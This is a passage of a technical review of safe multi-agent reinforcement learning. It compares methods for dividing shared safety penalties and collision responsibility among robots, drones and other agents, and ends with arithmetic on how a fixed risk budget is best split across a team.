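Gu and colleagues introduced two algorithms in 2021 that newer methods still use for comparison. Both are built for agents with separate costs and limits, but in some of the test tasks these costs amount to one team cost. In the Ant tasks, for example, each agent controls part of a single simulated robot, and every agent incurs a cost of 1 whenever the robot's body comes within 1.8 metres of a wall or the robot topples over.

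Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO) updates one agent at a time. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The algorithm puts the agents in a random order.
2. The agent at the front looks for the change to its policy that raises the team's predicted reward the most. The predicted cost has to stay within the limit, and the new policy has to stay close to the old one.
3. The next agent does the same, with the reward prediction updated for the changes already made, and so on down the order.
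4. If an agent finds no change that meets the cost limit, it takes a step that only lowers the cost.

The policies have to change slowly because the predictions come from data the team collected under its old policies. Gu and colleagues prove that if an idealised version starts from a safe policy, it never lowers the team's reward and keeps every agent within its limits in every round. The practical version approximates these calculations from samples, so it can't guarantee safety in every episode, as Zheng and colleagues note.

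When MACPO is applied to a single team cost, who corrects a violation depends on whether the cost prediction is updated between agents. Suppose a team of three agents is 3 units over the limit, and each agent can remove at most 2 units per round. With updated predictions, the first agent removes 2 units, the second removes 1, and the third is free to pursue reward. Zheng and colleagues describe the method this way for a shared cost. The order changes at random each round, so no agent is always first. In Gu and colleagues' own version, each agent's cost prediction assumes that the others keep their old policies. With copies of one team cost, every agent would try to remove all 3 units, and the team could overcorrect.

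MAPPO-Lagrangian replaces MACPO's hard limits with penalties. Each agent has a separate multiplier for each of its costs. The multiplier resets to zero at each of the agent's turns, then rises over a few gradient steps if the predicted cost is above the limit. Gu and colleagues used five steps and found that this could be too few early in training. Over five training runs per task, both algorithms brought costs to about zero, while methods without constraints often broke the limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, but neither beat the best unconstrained method on reward in any task.

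### Why separate multipliers stay equal

It might seem that giving each agent its own multiplier would let training find a different penalty for each. That doesn't work if all the multipliers respond to the same team cost. The update for agent $i$ is

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\big[\lambda_i+\eta_\lambda(\hat C-d)\big]_+$$

and nothing inside the brackets except $\lambda_i$ itself depends on the agent. Multipliers that start equal therefore receive the same change every time and stay equal. If they start at 1 and 3, they remain 2 apart until the lower one reaches zero, after which the gap can only shrink. For example, a period under budget that lowers both by 2 would leave them at 0 and 1. The update never uses any information about which agent caused the damage or which could most easily avoid it.

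Cao and colleagues saw this happen in their building task. Three buildings with separate multipliers, all started at the same value and fed the same district cost, gave exactly the same results as three buildings with one shared multiplier. (In their other three tasks the results differ, and the explanation they give covers only the buildings.)

### Charging the agents with the most influence

SafeDiSTL, the method of Zheng and colleagues, keeps one multiplier for the team but divides each charge among the agents. It first decides when to charge. The team's cost for an episode is the depth of its worst violation, such as how far a load intrudes into the safety margin around an obstacle. The method charges the team only when the violation becomes deeper than at any earlier point in the episode:

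$$\Delta c_t=\Big[c_t-\max_{s<t}c_s\Big]_+$$

If the load intrudes by 0, 2, 5, 3 and 6 centimetres at successive steps, the charges are 0, 2, 3, 0 and 1, which add up to the worst intrusion of 6.

To divide a charge, the method measures how sensitive the violation is to each agent's action at that moment:

$$z_{i,t}=\left\|\frac{\partial(-\tilde\rho)}{\partial a_{i,t}}\right\|,\qquad w_{i,t}=\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}},\qquad \tilde c_{i,t}=N\,w_{i,t}\,\Delta c_t$$

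Here $\tilde\rho$ is a smoothed version of the smallest safety margin in the episode. Its derivative is computed by working backwards through the simulation, so $z_{i,t}$ includes both the immediate and delayed effects of an action. If three robots have sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A penalty of 3 for each robot then becomes 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9. The factor $N$ keeps the average penalty at 3. If all the sensitivities are zero, the robots share the penalty equally.

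The algorithm assigns the penalty at the step where the violation gets worse, even if the mistake came earlier. To account for earlier actions, it trains a predictor of each agent's future penalties and discourages actions that increase them. The multiplier still depends on the team's total cost, so dividing the penalty among agents doesn't change the budget.

SafeDiSTL is designed to avoid the deadlock in Zheng and colleagues' example of three robots pushing a shared load. Equal penalties discourage all three from what they were doing, including the two whose forward pushes were useful, and their corrections work against each other until the load stops. SafeDiSTL instead assigns most of the penalty to the robot whose push can steer the load clear. All three robots run the same neural network, which learns how to act in a given position around the load. A robot that moves into the steering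 position can therefore use what the network learned from another robot there.

The main test is the safe-success rate, the percentage of episodes in which the team reaches its goal without a violation. In the transport task, three robots push a package past one, two or three obstacles. In the navigation task, four agents pass through two barriers while staying close enough to keep in radio contact. The table gives means and standard deviations over six training runs. "Equal charges" is the same method with the charge divided equally, using the better of two rules for updating the multiplier.

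| Task | No constraint (MAPPO) | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Equal charges | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, one obstacle | 8.8 ± 4.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 ± 3.7 | 5.6 ± 7.7 | 35.6 ± 9.6 |
| Transport, two obstacles | 2.5 ± 1.3 | 0.0 | 4.5 ± 0.9 | 4.1 ± 4.0 | 16.2 ± 11.0 |
| Transport, three obstacles | 1.0 ± 0.8 | 0.0 | 2.2 ± 1.0 | 0.6 ± 0.7 | 3.5 ± 2.3 |
| Navigation | 0.8 ± 1.0 | 4.4 ± 2.0 | 32.8 ± 8.6 | 2.6 ± 2.6 | 43.9 ± 4.4 |

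The comparison with equal charges is the most informative because that version uses the same network as SafeDiSTL and measures violations the same way, so the gap comes mostly from how the method divides the charge. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian differ from SafeDiSTL in several ways. They train a separate network for each agent, and they add up the violation at every step instead of counting only violations worse than any before.

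The transport results are also consistent with deadlock, since a team that barely moves its package rarely hits anything. With one obstacle, the teams with equal penalties kept the package clear of the obstacle in about 75% of episodes but delivered the package in at most 8.4%. SafeDiSTL kept it clear in 82% of episodes and delivered it in 42%. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL kept the package clear in only 17% of episodes, compared with 62% to 71% for the teams with equal penalties. It did better overall only because the other teams almost never reached the goal.

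In navigation, SafeDiSTL outperformed MAPPO-Lagrangian because it reached the goal more often (72% of episodes against 53%). The two kept the group connected about equally often (55% and 57%). Penalizing every agent equally worked better in this task with the step-by-step cost than with the running maximum, but still reached only 12% safe success.

The traffic task gives a different answer. Six districts send cars to each other through one city centre, each district controls how fast its cars enter, and the shared constraint caps the number of cars in the centre. These figures are percentages of the unconstrained team's results:

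| Method | Completed trips | Time above the cap |
|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 47.6 ± 0.7 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 42.5 ± 1.6 | 0.9 ± 2.3 |
| Equal charges, step-by-step cost | 38.8 ± 23.5 | 0.0 |
| Equal charges, running maximum | 78.6 ± 1.8 | 0.5 ± 0.9 |
| SafeDiSTL | 71.4 ± 6.6 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

SafeDiSTL completed far more trips than MACPO or MAPPO-Lagrangian, but charging all agents equally with the same cost measure led to even more trips, with about the same time above the cap. Under equal charges, switching from the step-by-step cost to the running maximum roughly doubled the number of trips. The cost measure therefore explains the improvement in this task better than the division of the charge does, possibly because every district adds cars to the centre in much the same way, so distinguishing between districts gains little. The rule for updating the multiplier also mattered. When the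 Adam optimiser was used instead, the centre stayed above its cap for as long under equal charges and the running maximum as it did with the unconstrained team.

SafeDiSTL needs a differentiable simulator, which is hard to build for tasks with a lot of physical contact. The alternative is to estimate the sensitivities by changing each action slightly and rerunning the simulation, which takes many more runs. Zheng and colleagues also warn that charges that add up to the total cost can still change the direction of learning. Equal charges follow the gradient of the team's actual problem, though noisily, while weighted charges follow a different gradient. A robot with a large weight may therefore become more cautious than the team's problem requires, and one with a small weight less cautious. All the tests were in simulation, and the results cover success and violations but not how evenly the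 charges were spread across the robots.

### Learning the shares that raise total reward

SafeDiSTL is based on how much each agent affects the danger, whereas Cao and colleagues' method, Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation (LiRA), is based on how much each agent gives up by avoiding it. LiRA is for agents that each have their own reward, such as the comfort of one building. It searches for the penalty shares $\rho_i$ that maximize the total reward, $W=\sum_i\alpha_iJ_i$, where $J_i$ is agent $i$'s expected reward and $\alpha_i$ is the weight the designer gives it.

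LiRA learns the shares during training by trying them out:

1. It saves the current state of training.
2. From that point it runs several independent copies of the training for a few updates, with the current shares, and measures the total reward that each copy reaches.
3. It estimates which small change in the shares would have raised the total reward, and makes that change.
4. It discards the copies, returns to the saved state and continues the real training with the new shares.

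Changing the shares affects what agents learn from the same data, and their altered policies then collect different data. The estimate has to include both effects. This takes at least two updates, because the copies collect their first batch of data before any policy has changed. In the building task, LiRA ran eight copies for two updates each, so it discarded 16 short updates for every 10 it kept.

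Cao and colleagues prove that the choice of shares can matter even if the team's cost stays the same. The theorem concerns an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better for itself within the shared limits by changing only its own policy. It makes three groups of assumptions:

- Each agent's reward is a smooth, concave function of its own policy, so it has a single peak and no separate hills. The shared costs are convex, and some joint policy keeps all of them strictly under budget.
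- The agents' rewards respond to changes in the policies in a way that rules out more than one equilibrium for a given set of shares (strong monotonicity).
- The same constraints remain binding as the shares vary, each with a positive price, and none of them duplicates another.

Under these assumptions, each set of shares leads to exactly one equilibrium, which changes smoothly as the shares change. Every binding cost stays at its budget because $\lambda$ adjusts, but the total reward can change. The theorem doesn't identify the best shares. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that neural network policies violate its assumptions, so the theorem explains why shares could matter in their experiments but doesn't guarantee that they do.

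They give a small game that can be solved exactly. Agent $i$ would like to take the action $b_i$ and loses reward as it moves away from it, while the shared cost depends on the sum of all the actions:

$$J_i=-\tfrac12(u_i-b_i)^2,\qquad C=\tfrac12\Big(\sum_iu_i\Big)^2\le d$$

Take two agents with $b=(2,2)$ and $d=2$. Left alone, each would choose 2, for a sum of 4 and a cost of 8. The limit allows a sum of only 2, so together the agents have to give up 2 units. At equilibrium, each gives up a part equal to its penalty share:

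$$u_i=2-2\rho_i$$

| Penalty shares | Actions | Team cost | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3/4, 1/4 | 0.5, 1.5 | 2 | −1.25 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2 | −2 |

The cost is 2 in every row, but the total reward falls as the burden becomes more concentrated. If both agents' rewards count equally, the total reward in this game is $-2/N_{\text{eff}}$, where $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of agents bearing the burden. Equal shares are best because each unit an agent gives up lowers its reward by more than the one before. The last row is the limiting case, since the theorem requires every share to be positive.

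With equal shares, both agents face the same penalty per unit of risk, which matches the optimal planner's rule for splitting risk. The best shares become unequal if the designer cares more about one agent's reward. If the first agent's reward counts three times as much, the best shares are 1/4 for the first agent and 3/4 for the second, and the weighted total reward is −1.5, compared with −2 under equal shares.

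Unequal shares can also help if agents affect each other's rewards. In a second game from Cao and colleagues, two agents each want one unit of both resources, but only one unit of each is available. Agent 1 benefits when agent 2 uses the first resource and suffers when agent 2 uses the second, and the reverse is true for agent 2. The best solution assigns agent 1 three quarters of the penalty for the first resource and one quarter of the penalty for the second. This gives a total reward of −0.375, compared with at best −0.5 when the same shares apply to both resources. Each agent still bears half of the penalty overall, so the gain comes from matching the shares to the resources.

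Cao and colleagues compared LiRA with equal shares and with separate multipliers in four simulated tasks. Three buildings manage their electricity use under a grid cap, 400 agents each manage the stock of one product under limits on rejected orders, seven agents harvest a common resource, and four cars share a limit on safety events. The figures are means and standard deviations over three training runs, or six for the car task.

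| Task | Measure | Limit | Equal shares | Separate multipliers | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Total reward (thousands) | | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −14.51 ± 1.66 |
| | Demand above the cap (kWh) | 28.76 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.73 ± 7.48 |
| Inventory | Total reward (millions) | | −596.31 ± 5.00 | −597.27 ± 3.76 | −591.36 ± 4.48 |
| | Rejected orders, first link (millions) | 20.35 | 21.51 ± 0.25 | 21.56 ± 0.23 | 21.30 ± 0.18 |
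| | Rejected orders, second link (thousands) | 32.69 | 27.71 ± 2.31 | 27.54 ± 2.21 | 28.68 ± 0.90 |
| Harvest | Total reward | | 42.73 ± 12.22 | 44.73 ± 3.79 | 50.27 ± 2.53 |
| | Shared cost | 68.00 | 33.24 ± 10.08 | 33.38 ± 5.18 | 36.82 ± 2.40 |
| Driving | Total reward | | 49.72 ± 22.20 | 60.94 ± 13.45 | 64.26 ± 19.98 |
| | Safety events per 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.017 ± 0.343 | 1.337 ± 1.466 | 0.890 ± 0.407 |

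LiRA has the highest average reward in all four tasks, but its range overlaps with the range for equal shares in each. Its largest gain is 14.5 points (29%) in the driving task, where the runs with equal shares have a standard deviation of 22. The methods used matching random seeds, so a run-by-run comparison might show a more consistent advantage than the ranges do. Still, three or even six runs are weak evidence for differences of this size.

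Two of the tasks are also weak tests of how to split a limit that the team meets exactly, which is the case the theorem covers. In the inventory task, all three methods exceeded the limit on the first link by about 5%. In the harvest task, the cost was only about half the limit. If it was also that low during training, $\lambda$ would have dropped to zero, and how the agents shared the penalty would have made no difference. Any real benefit from LiRA would then have to come from early training, before the penalty disappeared.

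The building result depends heavily on LiRA's settings. Cao and colleagues tried six variations, changing one setting at a time, on the same three seeds. All six exceeded the grid budget on average, and three earned less total reward than equal shares did. When LiRA looked three updates ahead instead of two, the average reward fell from −14.51 thousand to −18.13 thousand, and with four updates it fell to −19.03 thousand.

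LiRA learned shares of 0.395, 0.387 and 0.218 for the three buildings, a moderate change from an equal split. These shares come from one training run. In the matched test episode, the total reward was 4.88 thousand higher than with equal shares, and the first building received 4.43 thousand of that gain. The second building gained only 0.48 thousand, although its share was nearly the same as the first's, and the third lost 0.03 thousand.

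The first two buildings gained by overcooling less. Under the learned shares, the first was below its comfort range for 269 of the 719 steps, down from 314 with equal shares, and the second for 164, down from 232. Overcooling makes a building less comfortable and wastes electricity, so a fully trained policy would likely avoid it even without a penalty. All the agents' rewards also had equal weight in these experiments. The larger penalties may therefore have helped mainly by correcting policies that hadn't finished learning. If so, longer training might remove much of the benefit, and the learned shares reflect which policies were still poor more than which buildings ought to bear larger penalties.

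### Who gives way at run time?

A penalty works slowly, by changing a policy over many episodes. Robots and cars that are about to collide need a rule that applies immediately, and this raises the same question of who should give way. Researchers often use a control barrier function for this, a measure $h$ of how safe the current situation is. For two robots, $h$ can be the squared distance between them minus the square of the minimum safe distance. The rule is

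$$\dot h\ge-\gamma h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The robots may approach each other quickly while they are far apart, but the permitted speed shrinks to zero as they reach the minimum distance. A safety filter takes the action that each robot wants and replaces it with the closest one that obeys the rule.

The rule limits the two robots' combined approach speed. Suppose the limit at their present distance is 4 metres per second. Each robot can approach at 2, or one can approach at 3 and the other at 1. Any split that adds up to 4 is safe.

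Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2023), in *Risk-aware Safe Control for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via Dynamic Responsibility Allocation*, set the split according to how much danger each robot is in. Each robot has a risk score $R_i$, which is higher if other robots are near it or approaching it fast. In a pair, robot $i$ gets the fraction

$$w_i=\frac{R_j}{R_i+R_j}$$

of the permitted approach. A robot with three times its partner's risk score gets a quarter, or 1 metre per second in the example, and its partner gets 3. Lyu and colleagues call $w_i$ a responsibility share, but a larger share means more freedom to move, so it works in the opposite direction to a penalty share. Their rule holds back the robot with the greater exposure, whether or not it caused the danger.

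The robots can apply the rule without exchanging messages, because each can calculate the scores from the positions and speeds it observes. The score also accounts for robots outside the pair. For example, a car merging between two others gets less freedom as the gap around it closes.

In 50 simulated merges with three cars, Lyu and colleagues found that no two cars came within the 5-metre safety distance. They also had six robots swap places, and all six reached their goals 4.7% faster with changing shares than with fixed equal shares. With equal shares, two robots caught in the middle blocked the others by trying to force their way out. With changing shares, those two had the highest risk scores, so they stopped and waited while the others moved round them. The gain is modest and comes from a single scenario, but the test shows how an uneven split can prevent the kind of standoff that Zheng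 and colleagues describe for the three robots and their load.

Other researchers learn the split from human behavior. In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) used real driving data to learn how drivers share responsibility for avoiding a collision, and let the split depend on the scene. An automated car that knows how much other drivers usually give way doesn't have to plan for the worst case, which would make it overly cautious. Cosner and colleagues also used the learned splits to analyze unsafe driving after the fact.

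Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, define responsibility as an agent's willingness to depart from what it wanted to do. Leaving out some small technical terms, their filter chooses the actions that minimise

$$\sum_i\gamma_i\,\|u_i-u_i^{\text{des}}\|^2$$

subject to the barrier rule, where $u_i^{\text{des}}$ is the action that agent $i$ wants and the weights $\gamma_i$ add up to 1. (These weights are unrelated to the constant $\gamma$ above.) A small weight makes it cheap for an agent to change course, so that agent gives way more. If two robots have to reduce their closing speed by 4 metres per second and their weights are 1/4 and 3/4, the first slows down by 3 and the second by 1. At a weight of zero, an agent makes the whole correction itself.

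Remy and colleagues infer the weights from recorded behavior. They start with a guess, calculate what the filter would have made each agent do, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference from what the agents actually did. The weights can depend on the agents' positions and on the road layout. The method needs an assumption about what each agent wanted, for example that it would have followed its usual path if nobody else had been there. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred weights can be wrong too, since a driver who was going to slow down anyway would appear to have given way.

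## Do learned policies in fact concentrate risk or spread it?

Published experiments don't yet show whether learned policies concentrate risk or spread it, because researchers who train teams under safety constraints usually report a single safety cost for the whole team. The only available evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on how learned teams divide other things, such as captures, rewards and travel. In some of these, one agent ends up with most of the captures or reward, while in others the split is close to even. Teams seem to concentrate work when a task needs distinct roles or when the agents start from unequal positions. If the concentrated work is also the dangerous work, the risk should be concentrated too, but none of these experiments tested that.

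### What safety studies report

Gu and colleagues plot a single cost curve for each method and task, even though their model gives every agent its own costs. Ji and colleagues likewise report one number per method and task in their benchmark, the cost as a multiple of the limit. For example, MACPO scores 1.28 on a running robot whose joints are divided between two agents. This means the cost was 28% over the limit, but the score doesn't show which agent was responsible.

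In tasks like this one, a breakdown of each agent's exposure to risk would not be very informative. The agents control different joints of the same body, and the safety cost depends on the body's speed, so they all face the same danger and can differ only in how they contribute to it.

A breakdown by agent would be more useful when the agents are separate robots. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) counts collisions between agents as the cost and reports the average cost per step per agent, which hides the split, like Patel and Truong's average. *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports accumulated cost and success rate for teams of different sizes, but not how the agents divide the cost.

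Collisions between agents limit how concentrated exposure can be. Each one involves at least two agents, so no agent can account for more than half of all involvements, and the effective number of bearers can't fall below 2. This limit doesn't apply to collisions with walls or obstacles, which can involve a single agent.

*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) argues that safety in cooperative learning is inherently a team-level concept, because a collision between two agents can affect the whole team. That is a good reason to set a team limit, but an operator may still need to know which robot is most likely to be hit. For some tasks, researchers could probably work this out from existing data. Kushwaha and colleagues note that if each unsafe event belongs to one agent, the team's cost is the sum of the agents' own costs.

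None of these studies reports how safety cost is distributed across agents. Another study may, but reporting it is not standard practice. The closest figures from 2026 are for the three buildings trained by Cao and colleagues, which had nearly even shares of the penalty, but those shares don't measure risk.

### Three pursuers and one capturer

The clearest evidence of a learned team concentrating its work comes from a simulated chase. Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, trained three pursuers to catch an evader. Each pursuer chooses a heading and moves at a fixed speed. The evader follows a fixed rule that steers it away from the pursuers and through the widest gap between them. A capture adds 50 points to the team's reward, and each step without one subtracts 0.1. All three pursuers receive the team's total reward, whichever one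 makes the capture.

Training lasted 125,000 episodes, during which the pursuers' speed fell from 1.2 to 0.4 times the evader's. A pursuer faster than the evader can catch it alone, but slower pursuers have to work together. Grupen and colleagues then ran 100 test chases for each of five training runs, at several fixed speeds.

When all the agents moved at the same speed, one pursuer made most of the single-pursuer captures, while the other two herded the evader towards it. If "most" means more than half, the effective number of capturers is below 2.7 out of 3. The pursuers had equal abilities and no assigned roles, so the division of labor came from training.

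The shared reward was important for cooperation. When each pursuer earned points only for its own captures, the team's success rate dropped quickly once the pursuers were no faster than the evader. With a shared reward, the team's success rate held up even when the pursuers moved at half the evader's speed. But a shared reward is the same whichever pursuer makes the capture, so it gives the team no reason to take turns.

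Grupen and colleagues then made the three pursuers use identical policies. They prove that this gives every pursuer the same distribution of rewards if the pursuers have equal abilities and their starting positions are interchangeable. In the tests, the captures were spread evenly among the pursuers. Using identical policies lowered the success rate only slightly when the pursuers were fast, but below 0.9 times the evader's speed the rate fell steeply, and much faster than it did with separate policies. Grupen and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of fixed roles.

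A softer version lets the policies differ but penalizes the pursuers for acting differently in the same situation. It evened out the captures with little or no loss of success as long as the pursuers were at least 0.8 times as fast as the evader. With a moderate penalty, the team maintained its success rate even at 0.7 times the evader's speed by splitting captures slightly less evenly. With the strongest penalty, it did worse than a team with identical policies. In this game, then, an even split reduced success mainly when the task was hard.

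The fairness measure is the mutual information between an agent's identity and its reward, which is zero if knowing which agent it is doesn't help you predict what it earned. Its drawback is that a team that rarely catches anything also scores as fair. The slowest pursuers with separate policies scored well for this reason, as did a hand-written rule that sent every pursuer straight at the evader. A measure of how a team splits risk could mislead in a similar way if the team avoids danger by not doing its job.

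These experiments measure captures, not risk. The game has no safety constraint, and nothing in it can harm a pursuer. The experiments do show that equally capable agents can settle into unequal roles, but the risk attached to each role would depend on the task. The usual capturer would carry most of the risk if the evader could injure whoever caught it, while the two herders might carry more if the danger came from running over rough ground.

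### Specialists, lazy agents and unequal rewards

Specialisation may increase with team size. Gasparrini, Solé and Sánchez-Fibla (2020), in *Individual Specialization in Multi-Task Environments with Multiagent Reinforcement Learners*, trained agents to carry items from one area to a second (task 1) and from the second to a third (task 2). They measured each agent's specialisation as

$$S_a=\frac{|t_1-t_2|}{t_1+t_2}$$

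where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the numbers of times it did each task. An agent that does one task 90 times and the other 10 times scores 0.8. Two agents shared both tasks about equally, while in a team of six the agents specialised more. The trend appeared with two learning algorithms and was clearer with the more stable one.

If task 2 were dangerous, its specialists would carry most of the risk. If a team of six divided cleanly into two groups of three, the effective number would be 3, so even complete specialisation doesn't have to put all the risk on one agent. The study is a short abstract, its agents earned individual rewards, and it had no safety constraint.

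When agents share a reward, each is rewarded for its teammates' work whether or not it contributes, so some learn to do very little. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) presents a method that can detect it. Each agent's network first estimates quantities a person can understand, such as a teammate's orientation, and then uses those estimates to choose an action. The researcher overwrites an estimate and measures how much performance drops. If overwriting an agent's estimates about itself makes little difference, the agent was probably contributing little.

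The same method can identify agents' roles. In a capture-the-flag game, one agent's performance dropped only when Grupen interfered with its estimates of an opposing attacker and of its own team's flag, so he classified it as a defender. Its teammate, which turned out to be the attacker, depended on information about both opponents and both flags.

Laziness concentrates work on the rest of the team. If one of three agents does nothing and the other two work equally, the effective number of workers is 2. Risk may not be concentrated in the same way, because an idle robot in a busy doorway can still be hit.

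Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, provide figures that convert directly into effective numbers. They report Jain's index, a measure of evenness that equals the effective number divided by the team size. Multiplying it by the team size gives the effective number of agents among which the team's reward was divided:

| Game | Agents | Trained on the team's average reward | Trained on own reward | Trained with FCGrad |
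|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 2 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Cleanup | 4 | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.34 |
| Harvest | 4 | 3.53 | 3.74 | 3.84 |

FCGrad is Kim and Sycara's own method. When a change would raise either an agent's own reward or the team's average reward but lower the other, FCGrad favors whichever is currently lower.

Kim and Sycara built unequal opportunities into all three games. In Coins, one agent is green and the other is red, and 15 of 16 coins are green. An agent earns a point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses two points. The team does best if each agent collects only its own color, which would give an effective number of 1.13. The measured value of 1.05 is only slightly lower, so nearly all of the concentration came from the supply of coins.

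In Cleanup, agents earn points by picking apples, which stop growing if too much waste builds up. Two agents start near the waste and two near the apples. When all four trained on the team's average reward, one took most of the apples while another mostly cleaned. Agents trained with FCGrad divided the apples much more evenly and earned about as much in total, so good performance did not require an uneven split, unlike in the chase with slow pursuers. Agents trained on their own reward did badly in Cleanup and Harvest, so we can learn little from how evenly their rewards were split.

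Rewards can also be a poor guide to which agents bear a burden. In Cleanup, an agent earns nothing for cleaning. If cleaning were dangerous, the agent with most of the apples might be the safest member of the team, and the effective number calculated from apples wouldn't measure how the others divided the risk.

In a simpler navigation task, learned teams stayed close to an even split. In *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024) trained three agents to reach three goals without hitting each other or any obstacles. One version trained on goal assignments that minimized the total distance. Another trained on assignments that minimized the longest distance any agent had to travel, with an extra reward for keeping distances similar. In tests with up to ten agents, the second version was on average 21% fairer than the first, and its agents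 travelled 7% further in total.

Aloor and colleagues measure fairness as the mean distance divided by the standard deviation. If $F$ is this ratio, the effective number is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+1/F^2}$$

In one example episode with three agents, $F$ was 3.45 for the efficient version and 6.14 for the fair one. These values correspond to about 2.8 and 2.9 effective agents out of 3, so the efficient team had already divided the distance almost evenly.

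Distance is a reasonable stand-in for risk only if every metre is equally dangerous. Training penalized collisions, but the evaluation, which covered fairness, time, distance and success, didn't report which agents collided.

### How one shared network can produce different roles

Many teams run copies of one neural network, so all the agents share the same parameters. Such a team can still concentrate its risk, because a shared network only guarantees that two agents respond in the same way to the same input, and agents in different places receive different inputs. This is how the three robots of Zheng and colleagues can take different roles around their load while running the same network.

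Suppose all four survey drones run a network that has learned this rule: the drone nearest the cliff photographs it, at a risk of 4%, and the others stay away. If the operator shuffles the launch positions, the dangerous job passes from drone to drone, but if the north drone always launches closest to the cliff, it gets the job every time. The network is the same in both cases, so the launch positions determine whether the drones take turns.

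The pursuers with identical policies are similar. Any chase that ends in a capture by one pursuer has an effective number of 1, but different pursuers make the capture in different chases. The even split that Grupen and colleagues report is over many chases.

Agents with the same view can also end up in different roles, because many learned policies choose actions at random. If two robots reach a doorway together and each has a 50% chance of advancing, half the time one goes and the other waits. After that their views differ, so the network can produce different behavior for each.

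Some designers also give each agent a label. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) adds an identifying code to each agent's input in tasks where the agents control different joints of a simulated robot. With labels, a shared network can learn to always send agent 3 first, for example, so one agent could carry the risk on every run even if all the agents start from random positions.

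Position-based roles may be less reliable than permanent ones, which could be why identical policies did badly with slow pursuers. If two pursuers are about equally close to the evader, both may try to catch it, or both may hang back. Permanently assigning one pursuer to make the capture avoids this. A shared network also has a safety drawback unrelated to how it splits risk, because one defect in it can make every agent fail.

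### What pushes the split each way

The table lists factors that could affect how a learned team splits its risk. No study has measured these effects on risk, so every row is an inference from results about captures, tasks or rewards.

| Factor | Expected effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal abilities or starting positions | Concentrates | Measured for rewards by Kim and Sycara, without an equal version for comparison |
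| Tasks that need roles | Concentrates | Measured for captures by Grupen and colleagues |
| More agents | Concentrates each task on specialists | Measured for tasks by Gasparrini and colleagues |
| Early random differences | Concentrates | Inferred |
| Noisy credit | Probably concentrates | Inferred |
| Shared parameters | Spreads over many episodes | Measured for captures by Grupen and colleagues |
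| Symmetric starts | Spreads over many episodes | Inferred |
| Separate budgets | Spreads | Inferred |

Random differences early in training could explain why pursuers with equal abilities took different roles. Separate networks start with different random parameters, so one pursuer may happen to make a few more captures at first. It would then get more practice at capturing, while its teammates would get more practice at herding the evader towards it. This explanation is plausible, but Grupen and colleagues didn't test it.

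Noisy credit, in which a shared penalty also falls on agents that didn't cause the accident, could work similarly. An agent that happened to be near several early accidents may learn to avoid the dangerous work and leave it to the others. But noisy credit can also make the whole team too cautious, as in Zheng and colleagues' example of three robots that stop pushing their load.

The proof that identical policies spread rewards evenly also requires interchangeable starting positions. Those positions are probably not enough on their own, because pursuers with separate policies played the same game and still concentrated their captures.

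Separate budgets act more directly on each agent's risk. In the method of Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, each agent has its own multiplier, which rises when the safety signal it observes falls below a threshold. If each agent observes only its own safety, taking too much risk raises that agent's penalty and leaves its teammates' penalties unchanged.

Equal individual caps also set a minimum for the effective number. Suppose each of $N$ agents may use at most $1/N$ of the team's budget, and together they use a fraction $u$ of it. No agent's share of the risk can then exceed $1/(uN)$, so the effective number is at least $uN$. Four drones with caps of 1% each must split the risk evenly if they use the full 4%. If they use only 2%, two drones could carry all of it, which would make the effective number 2.

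Designers can also make evenness a constraint. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) uses Lagrange multipliers that adapt during training to keep workloads fair, and reports that the team's task performance held up. The same approach might work for risk if designers can measure each agent's exposure during training.

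## For the same team, is it safer to spread risk or concentrate it?

When a team divides a fixed amount of risk, the safer split depends mainly on whether the team can still succeed after losing an agent. A team that fails if it loses anyone is slightly safer with an even split. A team that can spare one agent is safer if a single agent takes all the risk, as long as the others can do without that agent. Both effects are small when the risks are small. Choosing the right agent to carry the risk matters much more. Sharing out the work also matters much more when an agent's danger grows faster than its workload, because sharing then lowers the total risk.

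The arithmetic is simplest when agents fail independently, meaning that one crash doesn't make another more likely. A storm that hits every drone at once breaks this assumption and makes losing several drones far more likely.

### Four drones and a 4% budget

Suppose the safety constraint allows the four survey drones to lose an average of 0.04 aircraft per flight. If each independently runs a 1% risk, all four return with probability $0.99^4$, or 96.06%, so the chance of losing at least one is 3.94%. The chance of losing exactly one is $4\times0.01\times0.99^3$, or 3.88%, and the chance of losing two or more is 0.059%. If one drone carries the whole 4% risk, the chance of losing at least one is 4%, and the chance of losing two or more is zero.

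| Split of the 4% | At least one lost | Two or more lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 3.940% | 0.059% |
| 2.5%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 3.955% | 0.045% |
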